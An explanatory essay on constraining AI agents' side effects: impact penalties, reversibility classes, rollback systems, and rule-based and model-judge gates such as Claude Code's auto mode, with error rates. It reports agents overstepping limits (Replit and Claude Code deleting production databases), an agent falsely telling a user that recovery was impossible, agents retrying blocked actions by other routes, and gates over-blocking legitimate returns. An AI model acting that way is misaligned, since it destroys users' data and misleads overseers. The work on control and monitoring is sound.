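All these limits require someone to decide in advance which effects to count. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward, looked for a measure that would not need a list of effects. They proposed penalising an agent for changing which outcomes remain possible. Deleting the only copy of a record makes it impossible for anyone to read it later, so the penalty is large even if nobody has told the agent that records matter.

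Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They first define how easily an agent can get from state x to state s:

R(x; s) = maximum over all plans of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the plan takes to reach s, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number just below 1. R is therefore 1 if the agent is already in s, lower if it needs many steps, and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty compares the current state, x, with a baseline state, b, which represents what would have happened otherwise:

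d(x; b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Only losses count. If an action makes some state easier to reach, that part of the penalty is zero.

Suppose an agent manages two storage volumes, A and B. It can delete either one in a single step. It can restore A from a backup in a single step, but B has no backup. The baseline is to leave both in place, and γ is 0.9. There are four possible states:

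| State to reach | From the baseline | After deleting A | After deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both volumes exist | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only A exists | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Only B exists | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither exists | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Deleting A makes the first state harder to reach by 0.1 and the second by 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. Deleting B makes the first and third states impossible to reach, so the penalty is 1.9 / 4 = 0.475, ten times as large.

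Turner and colleagues took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. They reason that a designer who gives an agent the wrong goal can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue many goals often preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

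Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. With one common choice of scale, the agent tries to maximise:

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In this formula, R(s, a) is the ordinary reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. In the example with two volumes, suppose one auxiliary goal is to have A's data and the other is to have B's. Each scores 1 if the data is present, 0.9 if it is one step away and 0 if it is gone. Deleting A gives a scaled penalty of 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, and deleting B gives 1 / 2 = 0.5. If λ is 1 and each deletion earns a reward of 0.2, deleting A scores 0.15 and deleting B scores −0.3, so the agent deletes only A.

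The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so AUP also discourages an agent from giving itself access to a new system, which would let it pursue more goals. But because the penalty is only subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward can outweigh it. If each deletion earned 0.6, deleting B would score 0.1 after the penalty, and the agent would do it. A consequence threshold would block the deletion regardless of the reward.

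### Choosing a baseline

Both measures depend on the baseline they compare the agent's actions with, and each obvious choice gives the agent a bad incentive. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change since it began, including changes made by other people, so it has a reason to stop a colleague from deleting a file. Krakovna and colleagues identified this kind of interference as a flaw in earlier penalties.

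A second option is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. Suppose a user asks the agent to rescue some files from a scheduled clean-up. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing them, it can reduce the penalty by deleting them, because they would be gone if it had never acted.

The stepwise baseline compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the same state. AUP uses this baseline, which gives the agent no reason to undo a rescue but can miss delayed effects. If the agent shortens a retention schedule today, the files will disappear tonight whether or not it acts again, so tomorrow's comparison shows no difference. The system therefore has to calculate the penalty when the agent makes the change, by simulating what would follow if the agent then did nothing. Krakovna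 and colleagues used such simulations, which only work if the agent has a good model of the world, including the provider's nightly clean-up.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. An agent halfway through moving a database from one server to another may cause more damage by stopping than by finishing.

### From simulated grids to language-model agents

The original AUP experiments used gridworlds, small boards of squares on which a simulated agent moves and changes objects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the AUP research, reports that AUP produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random, and that it compared favourably with a reachability method. These early results provide little evidence about how AUP would work for an agent with a command line and a company's credentials.

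The first obstacle is the number of states. A gridworld has few enough for a program to examine them all, but just 60 storage volumes, each of which may or may not exist, have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion billion. Relative reachability would require averaging over all of them or approximating that average well.

The measures also don't account for how much people value things. In the two-volume example, the penalty for deleting B is 0.475 whether B holds irreplaceable records or an unwanted temporary file with no backup. Weighting the states by importance would fix this, but someone would have to write the list of harms that the method was meant to avoid. The penalty also covers only what the agent itself could still do, so an agent might set up a second agent to cause an effect while keeping its own options much the same.

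Language-model agents don't normally calculate Q-values, so a deployer can't apply the original AUP formula to them directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring function, which could in principle be another model's ratings. The method also adjusts λ as results come in, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This would be useful to a company whose agent makes thousands of small, similar decisions. It is less reassuring when one deletion can cost $200,000, because a low average rate still allows that deletion to happen.

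## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and until when

A company can tolerate occasional mistakes if it can repair each one, but not a mistake that permanently destroys something. Anyone writing a rule based on reversibility therefore has to separate repairable mistakes from permanent ones, which is hard because an action with an undo command may still have lasting effects.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

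1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the act.
2. The responsible party can write that state back with the access it already has, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent at an online shop changes a price from $90 to $9. The shop's log contains the old price, so the shop knows what to restore. The manager who set the task can restore it if they have permission to edit prices, but not if only the software supplier does. The change becomes irreversible as soon as a customer sees the new price, which could happen within a minute.

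### Restoration, compensation and consequences

If a customer has already paid $9, the shop might cancel the order and offer a voucher. This is compensation, a further step to reach a state that people will accept in place of the original one. The shop may not know in advance how much compensation will cost. A refund may not be enough if the customer needed the goods for a birthday that has now passed.

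Undoing an act is also different from undoing its consequences. The manager can correct the price in seconds, but this does not cancel the sale or undo a competitor's decision to match the price. The difference is greatest for information. An agent that publishes a list of salaries can take the page down, but the people who read it still know what their colleagues earn. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message.

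They are less strict about side effects such as automatic notifications. If an agent edits a shared task and the software emails a colleague about it, they rate only the edit. They acknowledge that clearer guidance is needed on how to distinguish a disclosure from an incidental notification.

Relative reachability, the penalty described in the previous section, measures what the agent could still bring about, while the three conditions concern what the responsible people can restore. A backup helps to satisfy these conditions even if the agent can't access it, and is often safer that way.

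### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
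| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 also includes all changes to access rights, credentials, service availability and physical objects. By default, the software refers R2, R3 and R4 calls to a person and leaves R0 and R1 calls to any other rules the deployer has set.

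An ordinary program assigns the class. It looks up the tool in a registry, which gives a class for the tool's broadest effect, and then checks the call's arguments against rules that may lower that class. For example, a rule may lower the class of an editing tool in preview mode, which changes nothing. The rules have to identify a safe form of the call, because the absence of an obviously dangerous word is weak evidence that the call is safe. A database query that starts with "SELECT", the usual command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. If the program doesn't recognise a call, it assigns R4.

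A deployer can move some calls into R1 by saving a copy first. The deployer specifies what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Before the call runs, the program requires confirmation that the copy exists. If copying fails, the call keeps its original class. This works for a private file but not for a payment or a message, because restoring a copy can't take back what somebody else has received. The program only checks for the confirmation, so if a deployer confirms an incomplete copy, the call is wrongly classed as R1.

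### What MCP's own hints leave out

An MCP server can attach hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning it deals with things outside a closed system, as a web search does. None of these hints directly specifies how to undo a call, who may undo it, how much money or effort that takes or how long it remains possible.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much this matters by converting hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, closed destructive tools became R3, and closed non-destructive tools became R1. No combination of hints produces R2, so the converted scheme has no class for compensation.

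They compared the classes derived from the hints with those in their own registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. The hints gave a more severe class for 85 of these and a less severe one for 33. If a gate referred tools classed R2 or above to a person, using the hints instead of the registry would let through 20 tools that the registry would refer, and stop 41 that it would let through. Ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only.

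These differences don't show which side is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. The study is a preprint from their company, Two Much Labs, which develops the classifier. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, left two unrated for lack of evidence, and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148. This check was not independent either. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches.

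The disagreement was worst for R1, the class that matters most to a deployer who wants to let an agent change things without asking. Of the 31 tools the registry listed as R1, Sufi kept only one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. A deployer should therefore not rely on an R1 label to let an agent act alone unless somebody has tested the recovery in the deployer's own system.

### Few saved approvals in recorded runs

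The classes would be most useful if they let a gate request approval less often without missing dangerous acts. Waghmare and Sufi checked for this by applying several rules to each call in 2,158 recorded runs and counting how often a gate would have requested approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, one of them AgentDojo, and covered banking, office work, travel and customer service. Of these runs, 1,209 contained no attack.

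Under Waghmare and Sufi's main rule, the session guard, a call's class depends partly on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises any call that could send data outside to class R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The attacker had achieved the goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

| Rule | Attack actions sent for approval (of 29) | Approval requests in harmless runs |
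|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple rule about writing, but made nine more requests than that rule in harmless runs. Both averaged about 1.57 requests per run. The guard caught the extra 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. Without that assumption, both caught 18. The gain therefore came more from watching where data might go than from knowing which actions could be undone.

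Saving a copy before a change helped even less. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for R1, and only one of these was in a harmless run, so copying avoided one approval out of 1,904. These benchmarks consist largely of tasks such as bookings, payments and messages, where there is little to restore. Copying might avoid far more approvals for an agent that mainly edits private files, but the replay included no such agent.

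A replay also can't show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old.

### Undoing one change without losing later ones

Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can cause damage if somebody has worked on the same thing since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, in some cases a colleague then edited it too, and one of three methods tried to undo the agent's edit. The first method restored the whole saved copy, the second restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and the third merged the versions to remove only the agent's edit.

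| Colleague's later edit | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| The same line | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, had similar problems. The registry's recommended command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) was a soft reset. This usually worked, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a later commit, resetting by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place.

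The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. An agent that creates a table can undo this by deleting the table. If a colleague has added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroys that row too, yet the database looks just as it did before the agent started. A check that only compares the database with its earlier state would report success. The safest way to undo a changed value was to restore the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written, which preserved any later change someone else had made to that row.

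Each test used only two or four artificial examples, and no two people wrote at the same time, so the tests cannot show how often recovery fails in practice. They do show that an undo procedure needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. Undoing a change can also become harder every hour, long before any backup expires, because other people keep working.

### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

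A label in a registry is reliable only in the circumstances its author anticipated. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses the current state of the database to search for a way to undo each proposed action.

An expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Some tools have an exact inverse. Others have one only while a condition holds. For example, a shop can cancel an order until it ships. The effects of some tools can be compensated for at some loss, such as a cancellation fee. Tools that use something up or affect the outside world have no inverse. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards through the calls, looks for each one's inverse, checks any condition against the current data, and assembles the inverses into a sequence, π.

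Each step u in the sequence gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. In the tests, exact inverses scored 1, conditional ones 0.99 and compensating steps 0.855 or 0.81. The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

φ(π) = minimum over all steps u of φ(u)

The gate refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence's score, which is the lowest score of any step, is below 0.8. Steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 give 0.81, so the call can go ahead. Adding an email to a customer lowers the score to 0. Taking the minimum makes a refusal easy to explain, because it can be traced to one step, but it ignores accumulation, so ten compensating steps with ten cancellation fees score the same as one.

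The inverse sequence in POLAR is a hypothesis that a person can inspect, and it may not work. POLAR doesn't run the sequence or simulate the full result of the action.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, each with 150 attempted runs. On the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Only one model improved on the retail tasks.

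A gate based only on reversibility can block legitimate actions, as the retailer's results show. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the world outside the database, even though customers are often entitled to return things. With GPT-OSS-120B, POLAR blocked 150 calls to the tool for returning delivered items, and the model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The gains on the airline tasks don't show that searching for an inverse helps either. In a separate test with one of the smaller models, Kang and colleagues let the gate recognise only exact inverses. None of the airline tools had one, so the gate refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A gate that blocked every change would have done about as well, perhaps because weak models often make changes they shouldn't. The benchmark also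 scores completed tasks and doesn't directly measure prevented harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both points.

### SagaLLM: preparing the compensation in advance

A gate that allows only actions that can be exactly undone would block most bookings, because cancelling usually leaves some trace or incurs a fee. Database engineers handle such cases with sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to agents.

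A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and pairs each step with a compensating step, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything already done, in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The order in which an agent undoes its steps matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. An agent that created a folder and then moved files into it has to move the files out before it deletes the folder.

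In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a user plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Their system, SagaLLM, books the flight, then the Berlin hotel, then the train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, so the user isn't left with half a trip. In older systems, a programmer had to write the steps that undo each action, but in SagaLLM a language model writes them and separate agents check them. SagaLLM also records every step in a log stored outside the model, since a model can lose track of earlier steps in a long task.

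The word "rollback" tends to obscure this method's limits. Compensating for a hotel booking means cancelling it under the hotel's policy, which may allow no refund. A saga also runs its compensating steps only when the system detects a failure, so if the agent books the wrong city and every booking succeeds, nothing is cancelled. Compensating steps can fail too, for example if the hotel's website is down when the agent tries to cancel.

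In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four models working alone on four planning problems. In one problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:05 p.m., although he had already been there. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, because its log preserved what had already happened, but they also describe OpenAI's o1 as finding a workable but less precise plan. The comparison consists of worked examples and gives no success or failure rates. Because it concerns trip planning, it offers little evidence about whether the compensating steps would work on real bookings.

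Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified gate adapted from SagaLLM, which they caution is not a verified copy of the original. The gate beat the unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations, while POLAR did so in eight.

### Two deleted databases

Two real deletions show how much people's ability to recover data can differ from what they assume. Both companies got their data back, but neither could have been sure at the time that it would.

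In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The test version of the app used the same database as the production version, though he had assumed it had its own. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" (SFist, 2025).

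The agent then told the user that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback, which returned an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint and discarded all later changes. Before an agent starts work, people should read the documentation on how to restore the system, and preferably test the procedure.

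Replit has since separated test databases from production ones. According to its *Data recovery* page, customers can restore a production database to a moment in the last seven days on the Core plan, or the last 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A customer who moves from Pro to Core keeps only seven days, so downgrading can make an older mistake permanent. Customers have to roll back the app's code separately from the database.

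The second case happened at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his alexeyondata newsletter. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website in the same cloud account as the course platform. He managed both with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform relies on a state file that records what it has built, and Grigorev had left this file on his old computer.

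Without the state file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current state file with it. It then decided that a single Terraform command would be a cleaner way to delete the duplicates. The state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work.

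Grigorev had automatic daily backups, but the deletion removed those too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. A full record of the earlier state existed, but Grigorev could not write it back himself, so under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions the system he had thought restorable was at best hard to recover.

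Since then, he has kept some backups outside Terraform's control, so that the command that deletes a database doesn't delete them too. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also runs all destructive commands himself. The nightly test is the most useful of these changes for anyone who wants to rely on reversibility, because it gives recent evidence of whether the data can be recovered.

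### Harmful reversible acts and harmless irreversible ones

One objection to this kind of limit is that an agent can do serious harm with acts that it can undo. An agent that switches off a fire alarm for maintenance can switch it back on an hour later, but it can't undo the harm from a fire in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi agree that a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives, and they don't intend their classes to replace limits on severity. They put changes to a service's availability in R3, which would cover the alarm, but no one writing a registry can anticipate every case where an interruption is dangerous.

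Changes that are easy to undo individually can also take a long time to undo in bulk. If an agent wrongly renames 10,000 files and a person needs two minutes to check and restore each one, the repair takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A deployer therefore still needs a consequence threshold on the number of reversible changes, and should assess the harm that could occur before anyone undoes them.

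The opposite objection is that most irreversible acts don't matter. A message thanking a colleague can't be unsent, for example, but there is no reason to unsend it. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 115 of the 536 tools are in R4, and requiring approval for every call to them would tire people into approving without reading.

The solution is to let users authorise harmless acts in advance, which the R4 rule permits. A user might allow an agent to email four named colleagues about a project, and the gate would require approval for anyone else. The user could also let the agent make purchases that can't be returned, up to a small spending limit. Once scope and size have excluded the trivial acts, the gate's strictness with the rest depends on how reversible they are. Reversibility can't sensibly be the only test, as the blocked returns in the retail benchmark showed.

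### Why irreversible acts deserve extra caution

An irreversible act calls for more caution than its expected cost alone would suggest. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of natural land as their example. A developer who waits may learn that the land is more valuable untouched, and can still build if it isn't, whereas building today gives up the chance to use that information. They showed that this loss counts against building today, even for a developer who doesn't mind risk.

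To illustrate this cost with invented numbers, suppose deleting a storage volume would save $480 over the next year, but there is a 0.1% chance that it holds records worth $200,000. The expected loss is $200, so deleting it now is worth $480 − $200 = $280 on average. If the company waits a week and learns for certain whether the volume holds the records, it gives up about $9 of the saving and deletes the volume only if the records aren't there. Waiting is therefore worth 0.999 × $471, or about $470, on average. That is $190 more than deleting now, even though deleting now also has a positive expected value.

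If the deletion could be fully and easily undone at any time, waiting would have no advantage, because the company could delete the volume today and restore the records if it learned next week that it needed them. Extra caution is therefore worthwhile only when the act is hard to undo and new information is likely to arrive, so waiting a week doesn't help if nobody investigates in that time.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If an agent finds an attacker in a company's network and waits for approval to disconnect a server, the attacker may copy the customer database in the meantime. A deployer should compare which later options acting and waiting would each rule out, and can authorise the agent in advance to choose whichever is easier to reverse.

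### The cloud bill with a week's delay

In the cloud-bill example, a volume costs $40 a month, so keeping it for another week costs about $9. Deleting one of the 60 volumes at random carries an expected loss of $10,000. If there is even a one-in-1,000 chance that the delay reveals an irreplaceable volume before it is deleted, the delay pays for itself. Keeping all 60 for the week costs $560, less than a quarter of the $2,400 the company hopes to save each month. The agent could use the week to email the volumes' owners and ask which ones they need.

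The company could instead let the agent delete the volumes at once, after taking a snapshot, or full copy, of each. The deletion is in class R1 as long as the snapshots exist and the company can restore them itself. If the company keeps the snapshots for seven days, it can restore records that somebody notices are missing on day three. If nobody notices until day ten, the records are gone, and the company has lost up to $600,000 through deletions that the gate had correctly treated as reversible.

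The company should therefore keep the snapshots for as long as a loss might go unnoticed. If the accounts department uses the records once a quarter, seven days is far too short and four months is reasonable. At an invented price of $10 a month per snapshot, keeping all 60 for four months costs $2,400, as much as the deletions save in one month. The company could spend much less by inspecting the volumes first and keeping copies only of those it is unsure about.

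Who controls the snapshots also matters. The agent's original credential covers both projects, and in an earlier version of the example the agent erased records by shortening a retention schedule. If the same credential covers the snapshots, the agent could delete them in its search for further savings, much as the Terraform command deleted Grigorev's backups. The company should store the snapshots in an account that the agent can't access, and restore one as a test before the agent deletes anything.

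## Enforcing the limits: rules, model judges and people

The company in the cloud-bill example has to test its snapshots before the agent deletes anything, because a gate that checks only the proposed deletion can't determine whether a restore would work. Enforcing a spending cap requires no such test. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out in general terms which rules a gate can enforce while a program runs.

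### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and gates work this way. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or might have done instead.

He showed that these monitors can enforce only "safety properties", a technical term for rules that a program always breaks at a definite point. If σ is a run of the program and σ[..i] is its first i steps, a rule is a safety property if:

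for every run σ that breaks the rule, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] obeys it

"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it by recording whether the program has read a file and halting the program if it then tries to send a message. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property, because the service might still come however long the customer has waited. Once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

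Rules about what information an act reveals don't qualify either. Whether an email reveals anything about a database depends on what the email would have said if the database had been different, and a monitor sees only one run. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email after reading the database. This is why the path policy described earlier treated a lunch order and a leak as equally suspicious.

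Some safety properties are also unenforceable, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by watching for failures and blocking logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because the violation happens when time runs out, and there is no action to block.

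Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that call tools. A gate can enforce some rules exactly, meaning that it stops every violation and never blocks an agent that is complying. Examples are a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A gate can't guarantee this for a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, because something has to decide whether a text contains personal information, and that decision can be wrong.

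Ray also shows that a gate can enforce fewer rules when acts are irreversible. Suppose a rule requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate that must allow or refuse the payment at once cannot. Deployers therefore have a reason to build in delays where they can, for example by queuing outgoing emails.

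### What follows for the four limits

Schneider's result covers permitted-action lists directly, since access control is one of his examples, and Ray's covers spending caps. Extending these results to the other limits is an inference, not a published theorem, but most of it is straightforward.

A boundary around systems and data works like a list of permitted actions, because the agent crosses it by making a particular call. A limit based on purpose, such as Ray's rule about personal information, requires judgement. A threshold on a measured total needs only a reliable counter. For a threshold on future harm, however, the gate can only apply a prediction that someone made beforehand.

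A gate can't observe whether people could undo an act afterwards. It can check whether somebody has declared the act restorable and whether a recent test restore succeeded. It can't enforce a rule that staff must restore lost data before the snapshot expires, because that is a deadline like the one for deliveries.

All this assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with it. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. An agent that writes its own tools keeps creating new ways, so a deployer should block them with credentials and network limits before relying on a gate to recognise them.

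### Fixed rules

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable. The test used 300 labelled actions, such as shell commands and network requests. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, with a short prompt.

| Decider | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked or flagged | Median time |
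|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text patterns | 88.4% | 0% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Model judge | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules, then judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

In the combined version, the judge reviewed every action that the rules had not already blocked, and the stricter verdict applied. This caught nearly all the dangerous actions but held up about four times as many harmless ones as the rules alone did. Yang recommends the combination for production data and irreversible operations, and rules alone for everyday programming, where each needless refusal annoys the user.

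An early set of 22 rules gave the right verdict on only 44.3% of the same actions. Yang built both the rules and the test, which favours the rules. Yang also wrote a second set of 630 actions and added rules when the existing ones missed something in it. The expanded rules still missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions in that set, and 15.7% when Yang switched off the part of AgentTrust that undoes disguises, such as commands spelled in coded characters.

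Matching patterns in a command's text can't always determine whether the command is safe. For example, the same upload command may send a harmless file or a secret, depending on what another program feeds into it. AgentTrust also has a component that checks for dangerous sequences of actions, but it made no difference to the results because every test case was a single action.

Realistic rule sets get complicated quickly. The test policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules plus many lists and exemptions, and the paper describes such policies as error-prone. To catch mistakes before the agent runs, *Tether* has a language model try to write a mathematical proof that the rules can never lead to a specified bad state, and a separate program checks the proof. This finds only the gaps that lead to bad states someone thought to specify.

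Rules can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short checks on a call's arguments and the current contents of a database. The checks improved task completion as well as safety, because the calls they blocked would have corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish.

### A model judge in Claude Code

A model judge can handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the user would have agreed to an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, is the most detailed public account of a widely used model judge.

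Most actions never reach the judge. The gate first allows read-only tools and any action covered by narrow rules the user has set. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because version control lets people review them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.

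The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This stops the agent from arguing for its actions and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the judge. But if the agent cancels a job, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

Anthropic measured the judge on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

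| Version | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

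Ray proves that, for a given set of information and a given rate of misses, no judge or combination of judges can get the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum. More information can lower that minimum. Yang's judge, for instance, flagged routine copying to a test server, apparently because it had no information about what the server was for.

After Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied successful attacks, Anthropic later also gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated judge caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The company does not say whether false blocks increased.

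### Refusals, retries and an independent test

A judge's error rate on single calls can make it look safer than it is, because an agent can try again. Ray points out that blocking changes what the agent proposes next, so tests on recorded calls may not predict what happens in a live run. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which agents found other unsafe routes after a direct violation was blocked.

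Claude Code hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Even so, the chance that the judge misses a harmful action grows with each attempt, as it does over repeated runs. If an agent tried three different ways to do the same harmful thing, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the judge, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. A gate would be safer if it kept a record of what it refused and treated other routes to the same effect as the same request.

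Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing computer systems. The ambiguity probably explains part of the gap with Anthropic's 17%, since the judge's most common errors are about consent. Many risky changes also never reached the judge, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. A file there can control a live system, so undoing an edit with version control may not undo its effects.

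Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures are less informative than error rates because they show how often the judge interrupts work, but not how many of its blocks were right.

### People who approve too much

A person can know things that neither a rule nor a model has access to, such as that a colleague needs the records on a certain volume. But people are poor at checking a long series of routine requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

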